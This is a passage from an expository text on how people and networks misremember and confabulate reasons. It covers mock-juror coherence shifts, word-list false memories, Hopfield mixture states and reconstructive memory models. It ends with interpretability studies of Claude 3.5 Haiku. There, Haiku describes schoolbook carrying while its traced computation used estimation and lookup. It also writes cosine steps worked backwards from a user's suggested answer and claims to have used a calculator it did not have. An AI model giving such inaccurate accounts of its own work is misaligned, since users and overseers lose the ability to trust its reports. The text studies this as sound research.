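People might reach a verdict for some other reason and then rate the arguments for it more highly to feel better about their choice. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case before deciding. While they waited, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. The researchers then told them that the ruling would not be coming and asked for a verdict and final ratings.

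Among the 24 students who kept their first leaning, the whole shift had happened by the interim ratings. The researchers conclude that the growing agreement among the arguments helps to produce the verdict. But the students had to state their leaning just before they rated the arguments, and the experiments with dots and discs suggest that even a provisional choice can affect what follows. Some students may also have already made up their minds privately.

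Research on snack choices gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. People tend to look last at the snack they pick. In a well-known model, looking at an item makes it seem more valuable. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) reanalyses several sets of data and finds that two of the model's predictions fail. A model in which people look at a snack because they have already silently chosen it explains the last look, but doesn't fully explain how long people look at each item. If people often decide before they press a key, an experimenter can't assume that someone who hasn't announced a verdict is still undecided.

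Six of the 30 students changed sides between their leaning and their verdict, so at least some leanings were not firm decisions. Three switched to Quest, and their ratings of the arguments switched to favour Quest too. The other three switched to Smith but still rated the arguments as favouring Quest. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, but evidently a person's verdict can change without a matching change in how they rate the arguments.

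### Other explanations for the shift

The early questions were about other companies and general policies, while the later ones were about Quest and Smith. Some students may simply have found one side's case more convincing and decided accordingly. The researchers' third experiment deals with this better because it changed one detail and measured the effect. Of 64 students, half read that Smith had a history of honest concern about the companies he invested in, and half that he had a history of harming and libelling them. When Smith was described as honest, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% when he was described as unscrupulous.

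The detail also affected points that had little to do with Smith's motives. Excluding the dispute about motive, the two groups' average ratings were −0.27 and 0.01 before the case. Afterwards, the average was 0.93 in the group given the unscrupulous Smith and −0.71 in the group given the honest one.

Part of this could be good sense, since a man with a record of libel is more likely to have posted an unfounded message. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of the two explanations. A model in which Smith's character affected the arguments through the verdict fitted better than models in which it affected several of them directly. The comparison helps, but the models included only one-way effects, so they did not test the two-way links central to the theory. The effects that good sense can't explain were also the weakest. Smith's character has no bearing on free speech or on whether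 the Internet resembles a newspaper, and on both points the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* describes later experiments, using another complicated legal case, that support the general pattern. Changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict, but their ratings still shifted towards the verdict they favoured. When people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. People with different attitudes also showed these shifts, which suggests that the shifts don't depend on a particular prior opinion.

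### What the judges remembered thinking

Holyoak and Simon also asked students to recall their original ratings, and told them not to give their current opinions. In the second experiment, two weeks after the first ratings, those who had decided for Quest were almost exactly right on average. Those who had decided for Smith remembered favouring him by 1.32 points, when the true figure was 0.30. With only 18 people taking the memory test, the difference between the two groups' recollections fell just short of statistical significance.

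The third experiment gave a clearer result after only about half an hour. Excluding the question about motive, the two camps' original ratings had differed by 0.24 points, but they remembered a difference of 0.97. Students' recalled ratings correlated 0.57 with the ratings they gave after the verdict and 0.52 with the original ratings they were trying to remember. Their memories were roughly a blend of the two, much as people in the political study answered about halfway between their own opinion and the false one on the tablet.

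Suppose a student who decided for Quest says she did so because the Internet is essentially an electronic newspaper. She may well believe this, and the comparison may have influenced her verdict. But before she read the case, she probably found the telephone comparison about as convincing. If the network account is right, the newspaper comparison contributed a little to her verdict, which then made the comparison seem stronger, so she now reports a stronger reason than the one she had while her verdict was forming. Asking her how convincing she first found it would not reliably correct this, because her memory of her earlier opinion may have shifted the same way. The researchers could measure the change only because they had the students' original written ratings.

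## False memories in people and in model networks

The student judges in the libel case misremembered how strong their early opinions had been, but they had at least held those opinions. People can also remember something that never happened, and psychologists can produce such a memory in a few minutes with a list of words.

### A word that was not on the list

In *Creating False Memories*, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) revived a method that the psychologist James Deese had published in 1959. They took a common word, such as "sleep", and listed words that people associate with it, like "bed", "rest" and "awake", but left out "sleep" itself. In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, the students were told to write down every word they could remember without guessing. They wrote down the missing theme word 40% of the time, about as often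 as people recall words from the middle of such a list. In a second experiment with 15-word lists, the figure was 55%.

The students also took a recognition test, in which they saw old and new words and said which they had heard. In the first experiment they accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the absent theme words. They were sure about 75% of the words they had heard and 58% of the theme words, so confidence only partly distinguished true memories from false ones.

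In the second experiment, students also said whether they remembered hearing each word or just knew it had been on the list. They claimed to remember hearing 58% of the theme words and 57% of the real ones when they had already tried to recall the list, but only 38% of the theme words when they had done arithmetic instead. Trying to recall a list therefore helped students remember the real words but also made their false memories more vivid.

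In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all built to produce the effect, and found that some worked much better than others. The most effective lists produced false memories in 60% or more of the people who studied them.

### A network that settles on something it never stored

A simple artificial network can make a similar mistake. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982 as a model of how a group of neurons could store memories and retrieve them from partial cues. It has N units, each of which is either +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of these values across all the units. To store p patterns, the network sets the connection between units i and j to

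Wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (ξ¹ᵢξ¹ⱼ + ξ²ᵢξ²ⱼ + … + ξᵖᵢξᵖⱼ),

where ξ¹ᵢ is the value of unit i in the first pattern, and so on. Units that usually match across the patterns get a positive connection, and units that usually differ get a negative one. No unit connects to itself.

To recall something, the network starts from a cue and updates its units. Each unit adds up its input from the others,

hᵢ = Wᵢ₁s₁ + Wᵢ₂s₂ + … + WᵢNsN,

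where s stands for the current values, and becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. A state is stable if every unit's input has the same sign as the unit's current value, because then nothing changes.

It helps to define the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern as the share of units that match minus the share that don't. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. Putting the first formula into the second gives, apart from a tiny correction,

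hᵢ = m¹ξ¹ᵢ + m²ξ²ᵢ + … + mᵖξᵖᵢ,

where m¹ is the overlap with the first pattern. Every stored pattern in effect votes on what each unit should be, and its vote counts in proportion to its overlap with the current state. If the network is in the first pattern, that pattern's vote has a weight of 1 and the others have almost none, so the state is stable. Stored patterns are attractors, like the two valleys of the decision circuit.

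A majority vote over three random stored patterns produces a new pattern, in which each unit has the value it takes in at least two of the three. The new pattern differs from the first only where the other two both differ from it, which happens at a quarter of the units. It matches the first at the other three quarters, so their overlap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Its overlap with the second and third patterns is also 1/2. With three votes of weight 1/2, the input to a unit can take only four values.

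| Values of the unit in the three patterns | Share of units | Majority | Input to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three + | 1/8 | + | +1.5 |
| Two +, one − | 3/8 | + | +0.5 |
| One +, two − | 3/8 | − | −0.5 |
| Three − | 1/8 | − | −1.5 |

The input has the same sign as the majority in every row, so no unit changes and the mixture is stable, even though nobody stored it.

Whether the network ends up in the mixture depends on the cue. When all the units update at once and the cue partly overlaps with each of the three patterns, the network recalls a pattern correctly if its overlap is larger than the other two combined, because that pattern then outweighs the others at every unit. Otherwise, any two patterns together can outweigh the third, and the network goes to the mixture in a single step. For example, overlaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 lead to a true memory, while overlaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3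 lead to a false one.

This derivation assumes a large network with few stored patterns. In a small network, random patterns can overlap considerably by chance, and every further pattern adds a little noise to the votes. With 1,000 units and ten patterns, the noise from the seven patterns outside the mixture has a typical size of about 0.08, far too small to reverse an input of 0.5. With 100 patterns, the noise is about 0.31. Roughly 5% of the units with a two-to-one vote would then flip at the first step, and the mixture would start to degrade. In a true memory in the same network, fewer than one unit in a thousand would flip at the first step, because its inputs are about twice as strong as the mixture's weakest ones.

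### How far the comparison with word lists holds

The mixture resembles the absent theme word in some ways. It matches each stored pattern at 75% of the units, whereas the stored patterns match one another at only 50%. Similarly, "sleep" is closer to "bed" and to "awake" than those two words are to each other. The network reaches the mixture by the same rule that retrieves true memories, and nothing in the final state marks it as false. A separate mechanism could detect the unevenness of the inputs if it measured them, but not if it received only the final state.

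The comparison fails in other ways. The three patterns are random, while people make the error because the words are related. The students also knew the word "sleep" long before the experiment, so they were mistaken about whether they had just heard it. And a majority vote becomes less stable as more random patterns are included. The weakest input falls from 0.5 with three patterns to about 0.21 with fifteen, whereas people recall the theme word more often after longer lists.

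Giving the patterns something in common solves this last problem but creates another. Suppose each list word's pattern matches the theme word's pattern at 75% of the units and the words are otherwise unrelated. When the network is in the theme word's state, each list word adds an average of 0.25 to the input that keeps it there, so three words add 0.75 and fifteen add 3.75. The random variation in the input grows more slowly, from 0.75 to about 1.7, so longer lists make the absent theme word more stable. But with fifteen words stored, the other fourteen also outweigh any single word at the units where it differs from the theme word. The network would therefore retain the theme word but not the list words, whereas the students remembered more than half of the words they had heard.

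Researchers have used networks of this type to model how people recall lists freely, with memory jumping from one attractor to a similar one. *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* suggests combining such a network with word patterns that reflect meaning, which may explain why people recall related words that were not on the list. This is a proposal for future work, so for now the mixture state mainly shows that a memory system can settle on something it never stored even when all its parts work correctly.

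### Filling in from general knowledge

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, trace false memories to a different source, the knowledge people use to rebuild an event. In their model, a modern Hopfield network represents the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events. This network stores each event after a single exposure, then replays the stored events to train a second network, which represents the outer layers of the brain. The second network learns to compress events into a few underlying features and to regenerate them from those features.

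Regenerating an event distorts it towards what is typical. When Spens and Burgess trained the second network on handwritten digits and had it reproduce them, its versions of the same digit were more alike than the originals. This happened even though they trained the network without labels identifying the digits.

In a fuller version of the model, the first network stores the details that the second network predicted badly, but only a summary of what the second network could have predicted. This saves space, but it makes even a recent memory depend partly on general knowledge. The label given to an event also affects recall. When the model stored the same blurred shape once with the concept "cube" and once with the concept "sphere", it recalled something more like a cube in the first case and more like a sphere in the second. In an older experiment, people made similar errors when they drew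 ambiguous sketches from memory.

To simulate the word lists, the researchers first trained the second network on simple stories, each treated as an unordered set of words, so that it learned which words tend to occur together. The model then stored each experimental list as a summary plus a code for the occasion. When it received the code again, it often produced the absent theme word, because features that generate "bed" and "rest" also tend to generate "sleep". It forgot some words from the list, added a few other wrong ones, and recalled the theme word more often after longer lists, as people do. *Optimal forgetting* had earlier applied a similar network, trained on Wikipedia extracts, to the same task.

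This fits the experiments better than a mixture of random patterns does, because related words cause the error. However, the comparison with people was mainly qualitative. A model that stores only a summary of a list and an occasion code is also almost bound to have trouble telling the list's words from close associates, so its success partly reflects the choice of what to store. The students in Roediger and McDermott's experiments seem to have had more information than that, since they were sure of the real words more often than of the false ones.

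Spens and Burgess (2026) extend their earlier model from single scenes to sequences of events in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*. They use a language model to represent general knowledge. The memory store keeps the gist of a story and its most surprising passages, and the language model generates the rest. The retellings lose detail and shift towards the language model's predictions, much as people's retellings shift towards what they expect.

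If people rebuild decisions in the same way, they could falsely remember a conventional reason for a decision, just as they falsely remember "sleep" on a word list. Suppose the tenant remembers a row of star ratings, a high price and a friendly website. Reading the reviews would fit with all of these, so she might sincerely remember doing so even if she never opened them. Word-list experiments don't show that this happens with reasons, but nothing in the models suggests that reasons would be exempt.

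### What comes to mind first and last

A completely true account can also mislead if the speaker remembers some considerations more easily than others. When people hear a list of words and recall them in any order, they do best with the first few and the last several. A graph of recall against list position is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle. Psychologists call it the serial-position curve. Bennet Murdock plotted the standard examples in 1962, using lists of 10 to 40 words.

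The advantages for the first and last words in a list have different causes, at least in part. People have more opportunity to rehearse the first words, and fewer other words compete with them when they are presented. The last words are still fresh in memory, and people usually write them down first. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz (1966) had people count aloud for 30 seconds between the list and the test, which removed the advantage for the last words but not for the first.

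Suppose someone weighs ten considerations equally, one after another, and then explains her decision by listing the ones she recalls. Suppose also that she has an 80% chance of recalling the first, 60% for the second, 40% for each of the next six, 70% for the ninth and 90% for the last. On average she would mention 5.4 considerations. The first and last would make up 31% of those she mentioned, though they contributed 20% of the decision, and the middle six would make up 44%, though they contributed 60%.

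If she explained the same decision again the next day, the last two might have lost their advantage, with the chance of her mentioning each one down to 40%. The first two would then make up 30% of what she mentioned, up from 26% the first time, and the share of the last two would fall from 30% to 17%. Her explanation would now favour the beginning of the sequence instead of both ends, although the decision had not changed.

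No study seems to have tested this prediction directly on the reasons people give for their choices. A direct test would require giving people considerations in a known order, measuring how much each one affected their choice, and recording which ones they mentioned. The closest evidence comes from a 1963 study of impressions, in which Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert read people lists of adjectives describing a person. Early adjectives had the most effect on how much people liked the person described, but people recalled the late adjectives best. People's memory of the evidence can therefore be a poor guide to what influenced their judgment.

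The mismatch is likely to be smaller when people decide from memory, because a consideration they can't recall at that point can't easily influence the choice. It should be larger when they form a judgement as the evidence arrives, as the people watching flickering discs did. Someone may then have a strong primacy bias in the decision and a strong recency bias in recall. People also choose what to mention, and might leave out a consideration they remember well because it was trivial or embarrassing.

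### Recalling the last recollection

People who tell a story can later remember the telling as well as the event. In *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, Bridge and Paller (2012) measured how one recollection affects the next. Twelve people learned the locations of 180 pictured objects on a computer screen. They worked in blocks of 20, practising each object until they had placed it within 3.9 cm of its correct location twice in a row. After a 15-minute break, they placed every object again without being told whether they were right.

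A day later, the participants placed 120 of the objects again. They saw another 30 without moving them, and didn't see the remaining 30 at all. On the third day, they placed all 180. Because the answers were positions on a screen, the researchers could measure how far each one was from the original location and from the previous day's answer.

For the 120 objects that people had placed on the second day, the final positions were on average 4.92 cm from the original location and 3.59 cm from the previous day's answer. People put 69% of these objects closer to the previous day's answer than to the original location. More than half were within 2 cm of the previous day's answer, and fewer than 30% were within 2 cm of the original location.

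Recalling objects on the second day also helped people place them more accurately on the third day, compared with objects they hadn't seen the day before. Recalling something can thus preserve both the memory and its errors. The distortion wasn't confined to poorly remembered objects. Second-day errors averaged 4.68 cm for objects that ended up nearer the previous answer and 4.90 cm for the rest, a difference too small to mean anything.

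The second recollection may have changed the memory, or it may only have revealed a change that had already happened. If someone's memory of an object had moved 4 cm to the left overnight, both later answers would be off to the left and close together, even if the first of them had no influence on the second. Bridge and Paller acknowledge that the memory may have deteriorated before the second test, which then gave people a chance to rehearse the mistake. The experiment can't directly rule this out, because nobody knows where people would have put the unseen objects on the second day.

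The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp on the second day. A signal between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds after an object appeared was stronger when people were about to place it accurately. A later signal, between 0.7 and 1 second, was stronger for objects that people would place close to that day's answer on the following day. This suggests that brain activity during recall helped to fix the answer in memory. The evidence is modest, though, because it comes from only twelve people, and the later signal could partly reflect how settled the memory already was.

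In their third answers, people seem to have drawn on both the original experience and their last recollection of it. The second answers were on average 4.73 cm from the original location, and the third answers were 3.59 cm from the second. If people had relied only on their second answer and added a fresh error in a random direction, the third answers would have been nearly 6 cm from the original location, but they were 4.92 cm away. This is a rough calculation, and the edges of the screen could account for some of the difference.

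People can also misremember events outside the laboratory. In *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory*, St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013) used photographs to remind people of a museum tour while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They argue that being reminded of an event helps to stabilise the memory but can also let new information into it.

Explanations probably work the same way, although neither experiment included questions about reasons. Someone who gives a mostly accurate account soon after deciding may preserve details she would otherwise forget. If she gets one reason wrong, she may preserve that too, and her later accounts will agree with one another, so their consistency is weak evidence that they are true. People who defended a swapped choice face the same risk, since they often later remembered the swapped picture as the one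 they had chosen.

### When an earlier stimulus takes over

A memory can also go wrong within seconds, before anybody asks about it. In one common task, people or rats hear two sounds a few seconds apart and judge which was louder. Their judgements look as if the memory of the first sound had shifted towards the average of the sounds from earlier trials. They judge a loud first sound as quieter than it was, and a quiet one as louder.

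The usual explanation is that the brain has learned the average and uses it to correct an uncertain memory. Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2023) propose a different one in *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*. Their model has two attractor networks in which neurons stand for different loudness levels, and a localised bump of activity marks the level in memory. One network represents working memory and responds quickly. The other represents the posterior parietal cortex and responds slowly, so its bump often still marks a sound from an earlier trial. Input from the slow network sometimes moves the bump in working memory to the level of that older sound.

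On any single trial, working memory in this model tends to hold either roughly the right sound or an earlier one. The drift towards the average appears only when researchers combine many trials. Suppose the first sound is always 70 decibels and earlier sounds average 60. If an earlier sound replaces it in memory on 20% of trials, the average memory is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 decibels. The average is 2 decibels too low because a few memories are of the wrong sound, while most are roughly correct.

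The model builds on an experiment in which researchers temporarily silenced the posterior parietal cortex in rats. This reduced both the pull towards the average and the influence of the immediately preceding trials, but left memory for the current sounds intact. Boboeva and colleagues also ran new listening experiments with people. They report that the results agreed with their model and not with an alternative in which the brain combines its memory with a learned average.

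*Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network* (Schönsberg, Giana and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the same behaviour in another network, whose connections change continuously. The learning rule is close to Hopfield's and strengthens links between units that are active together. Recent stimuli leave traces in the connections, and these traces pull the memory of a new stimulus towards an average in which recent stimuli count most.

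For comparison with the network, 16 people judged which of two vibrations was stronger. They were right 90% of the time when a vibration of 80 millimetres per second came first and one of 105 came second, but only 69% of the time in the reverse order. When 105 came first, the memory of it moved during the wait towards the average vibration, which was about 80, and this made the two harder to tell apart. When 80 came first, it was already near the average, so the memory of it barely moved.

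Both networks reproduce the bias in an earlier set of listening data, so average performance on such tasks can't show which is right. If a memory shifts gradually, a person's account of the evidence will usually be a little wrong, whereas if an earlier item replaces it, the account may accurately describe the wrong occasion. For example, a doctor who sees many similar patients might explain a decision with a symptom the previous patient had. Neither model covers anything that complicated, but such a mistake would be hard to detect from the account, because every detail would have come from a real event.

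### Remembering what one did

All these experiments tested memory for things that researchers presented. An explanation of a decision also depends on remembering one's own actions, which psychologists have studied much less. In *Remembering what you did*, Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026) found that none of the 617 studies of memory for events in a recent review had measured whether people could remember what they had done or decided.

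People's memories of their own actions are hard to test. Someone who correctly says that she turned right in a maze may remember the turn, but she may instead be working out what she would have done, or simply making the same choice again. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by telling people which actions to perform. But then people can't use their self-knowledge, which Mazor and colleagues think is central to how people remember their actions in ordinary life.

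They propose that people combine whatever trace of the event remains with a self-model, a simplified picture of how they themselves think and behave. In their example, a person searching for lost keys vaguely remembers them in the bedroom, but she hardly ever leaves them there, so she looks in the kitchen first. The self-model mostly outweighs the memory unless the memory is clear. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she leaves her keys in the bedroom 5% of the time. If her memory fits the bedroom four times as well as anywhere else, the chance that they are there rises only to 17%. If it fits 100 times as well, the chance is 84%.

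This saves storage, because a person who behaves predictably doesn't need to record every action. But she may later remember an unusual action as a usual one. Similarly, someone who can't remember last Wednesday's breakfast may confidently name what they normally eat, as Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*.

Mazor and colleagues support their proposal with evidence from patients whose false memories concern their own habits. One, B.E., was a shopkeeper who had earned extra money by counting stock for other shops. Seven weeks after an operation on a brain artery, he kept describing stocktakes he believed he had just done. They often involved shops he had never worked for, so he can't simply have been recalling old events at the wrong time. When such patients say what they did in hospital the day before, they often describe their routine at home.

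When asked whether they read the paper that morning, people with Alzheimer's disease tend instead to reply that they always read it in the morning. They seem to use the same knowledge about themselves, but present it as a habit rather than a memory of that day. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often doubt whether they locked the door or turned off the stove. These actions are also habitual and easy to imagine, so on this account people can easily confuse imagining them with doing them. The evidence on memory in this disorder is mixed.

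Healthy people misremember their choices too, often in their own favour. In experiments, people who had divided money with a partner later overestimated how much they had given, mainly because they forgot their selfish decisions. This happened even when they were paid for accurate answers. In another study, people took an intelligence test and tried to recall their answers several months later. They remembered more correct answers than they had given, and even remembered correctly solving problems they had never seen.

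A flattering self-model would explain these results, but so would a wish to avoid unpleasant memories. An unpublished experiment by Seghezzi and others tests reconstruction more directly. People solved a puzzle by moving pieces into a target arrangement, and later judged which arrangements they had made along the way. They were more likely to falsely remember an arrangement that would have been a sensible step than one that looked similar but could not have been on the route. This suggests that people infer their moves from the goal. It doesn't show that they use a model of themselves in particular, since anyone who understood the puzzle could make the same inference about another player.

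Several kinds of evidence therefore give the proposal some support, but no study has tested it decisively. The proposal is also more about what people did than why they did it. A self-model applied to reasons would be a more personal version of Nisbett and Wilson's general theories, and it could explain some of the advantage that deciders had over observers in Morris and colleagues' study.

Mazor and colleagues point out that the self-model also has to learn from remembered actions, so errors in the self-model and errors in memory can sustain each other. If the tenant thinks of herself as someone who checks reviews, she may remember checking them before she rang the heating engineer. That memory becomes further evidence that she is careful, so the next time she picks a firm from the top of a list, she will be a little more likely to remember reading its reviews.

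## A language model that adds one way and describes another

Psychologists can rarely check people's explanations of their decisions against what happened in the brain. With a language model, researchers can record every number the network computes while it answers, then compare that computation with the model's explanation of it. The best-known comparison uses the sum 36 + 59.

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the network's internal activity. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another component processes the information at the token's own position. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The program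 picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Attention lets a model use its internal activity at earlier tokens, including partial results that never appeared in the text. The software running the model usually stores the part of this activity that attention needs. If the software deletes it, rerunning the model on the same text recreates it almost exactly, because later tokens can't change the activity at earlier ones. So when a user asks a model how it reached an answer, traces of the original computation are still available while it writes the explanation.

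### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another path used only the last digits. The network had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, which gave the result that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two results gave 95.

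This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. Haiku uses its estimate of the sum's size to choose between 85 and 95, while the method children learn at school uses the carried 1.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, also reports a path of intermediate precision and explains why the network needs a lookup step. A simple unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose such a unit responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, which both make 5. The combined input for those two sums is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must also respond to at least one of these, though neither makes 5. A unit that recognises only one sum therefore needs an intermediate step between it and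 the two numbers.

To test the paths, the researchers interfered with the network's activity. When they reversed the activity that represented "ends in 6", the last-digit path broke down but the estimate remained, and Haiku answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Doing the same to "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Interfering with the rough sizes of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

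Lindsey and colleagues then had Haiku answer the sum in one word and briefly asked how it got the answer. Haiku wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same paths as before.

The account is partly right, since adding 6 and 9 matches the lookup. But it omits the estimate that determined the tens digit, and it includes a carry and a tens column that don't appear in the trace.

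### How researchers trace a path

Single units in a transformer are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million units called features. Only a few hundred are active on a typical token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 6". For addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly what each feature responded to.

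An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features influenced one another on a single prompt. The strength of each arrow is

influence = activity of the source feature × strength of the connection,

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that reach it. If "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the lookup feature, it contributes 1. The researchers delete the arrows and features that matter least, then group similar features by hand.

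The influences add up this neatly only because the researchers hold attention fixed at its values for that prompt. The graph can therefore show which information moved between tokens, but not why. For one multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to activity at the correct option, but did not show how the network identified that option as correct.

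The substitute is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a smaller model with 18 layers, using prompts that the model answered correctly but without much confidence. The best substitute chose the same next token as the model half the time. For any one prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those corrections. Two networks can also produce the same output by different mechanisms. The interference experiments are better evidence than the graphs because the researchers ran them on the original model.

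Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. We therefore can't tell from the examples how often a model's account differs from its computation. The addition case is one of the better supported because the researchers could check its features on every possible sum.

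### Does the network also carry?

Other studies suggest that transformers hold more information about carrying than Haiku's graph shows. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training stages are public. A simple classifier could detect from the network's internal activity whether a column received a carry.

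Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the network to see whether the digit that depends on it changed too. On 64 pairs of test problems, one method produced the expected answer 1.6% of the time at an early stage of training and 12.5% at the final stage. Another method never produced it. The network contained information about the carry, but Dalton couldn't show that the network used it to add.

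A network can contain information about whether a sum needs a carry without carrying anything. Any information that distinguishes 6 + 9 from 6 + 1 also indicates whether the total exceeds 9, so a classifier could predict the carry from the activity of a network that only estimates and looks things up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers need to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network proves. However, Dalton's failed interventions don't show that carrying is absent, because they may have targeted the wrong place or assumed too simple a form of carry.

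Dalton also points out that no published circuit for addition lets researchers change one digit and have the carry update correctly, and questions whether these circuits are the whole mechanism. Other results are compatible with a separate mechanism. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model adds several numbers, its internal states for the same digit separate according to the incoming carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that the circuits for different digit positions work largely independently, and suggests that something else handles carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that information progresses through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in an orderly way, and takes this as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling it.

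Evidence from other models supports the general idea of combining several partial results. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents numbers as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 5 and 95 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10, so that circle gives only the last digit. The larger circles help to narrow down the rest.

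These studies examine how models add, but none seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer model by asking it how it did a sum and checking its account against a trace. The evidence for the mismatch still comes from one published exchange with one model from 2024. If Haiku also has a carrying mechanism that is missing from the graph, its account was incomplete rather than invented.

### A cosine worked out backwards

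Haiku explained the sum after answering it. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, it explained first, in a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4.

Haiku wrote out its reasoning as if it were calculating, and gave 0.8 for the cosine. The correct value is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the angle is in degrees. According to the attribution graph, the network got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or the division, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

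For comparison, the researchers gave Haiku a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it finding the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever answer the user suggested. The written steps look equally plausible in both cases, but only those for the square root describe a calculation Haiku did.

When the user suggested no answer to the cosine problem, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They acknowledge that the graph could have missed something, such as a guess that favoured values near 1 or −1, where cosines most often fall.

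The order of conclusion and argument is clearer here than in Holyoak and Simon's libel case, because the user supplied the conclusion and the network derived the supporting step from it. But the example is artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graphs don't explain attention, so they can't show why the network relied on the user's suggestion.

### A record that was still available

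Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku misdescribed how it did the sum because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It developed the two paths as training adjusted the network to predict answers well. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. Neither kind of learning rewards a match between the explanation and the computation.

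This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves. Haiku explained its answer with a good general theory of how people add on paper, carrying the one, but Haiku adds differently. Anyone who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" could have written the same account, so it provides no evidence that Haiku has privileged access to its own computation.

Unlike a decision circuit that has settled, Haiku still has the estimate of 92 and the final 5 in its stored activity. The fault may therefore lie in the report, which didn't draw on that information.

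But available information can still be hard to use. Attention in each layer reads earlier tokens at the same depth, so a later token can retrieve a result from the twentieth layer only once it reaches that layer itself, which leaves fewer layers to turn the result into words. This would be a serious obstacle for results computed near the top of the network. It should matter less for the addition, because Haiku has the separate partial results before its last layers, where it combines them.

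*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models can read their earlier states. The experimenters planted known concepts in the models' internal activity, which the models could sometimes notice and name. Some models could also tell their own output from words the experimenters had inserted, using traces of what they had been about to write. The paper calls this ability highly unreliable, and it was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are more capable than Haiku.

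Lindsey and colleagues published a trace of how the model produced its answer, but not of how it produced its explanation, so we can only infer that the explanation didn't draw on a record of the computation. Researchers could test this by altering one of the paths without changing the answer and checking whether the explanation changed.

### Is it fair to call this confabulation?

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who say language models can't explain themselves are confusing explaining an answer with tracing the mechanism that produced it. When someone asks a model "why?", it gives reasons from the subject in question, such as arithmetic, and people do the same without any access to their neurons.

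This is a reasonable defence of many explanations. Haiku's account correctly shows that 36 + 59 is 95, and it would have been a fine response to a question about why the answer is right. Bortolotti's imaginary customer Swati similarly took a question about causes as a request to justify her choice. But the researchers had asked how Haiku got the answer, and it replied with a list of steps it had supposedly taken. Haiku could have given an accurate answer without describing individual units. "It's a bit over 90 and it ends in 5" is something a person might say about mental arithmetic, and it would have been much closer to the truth.

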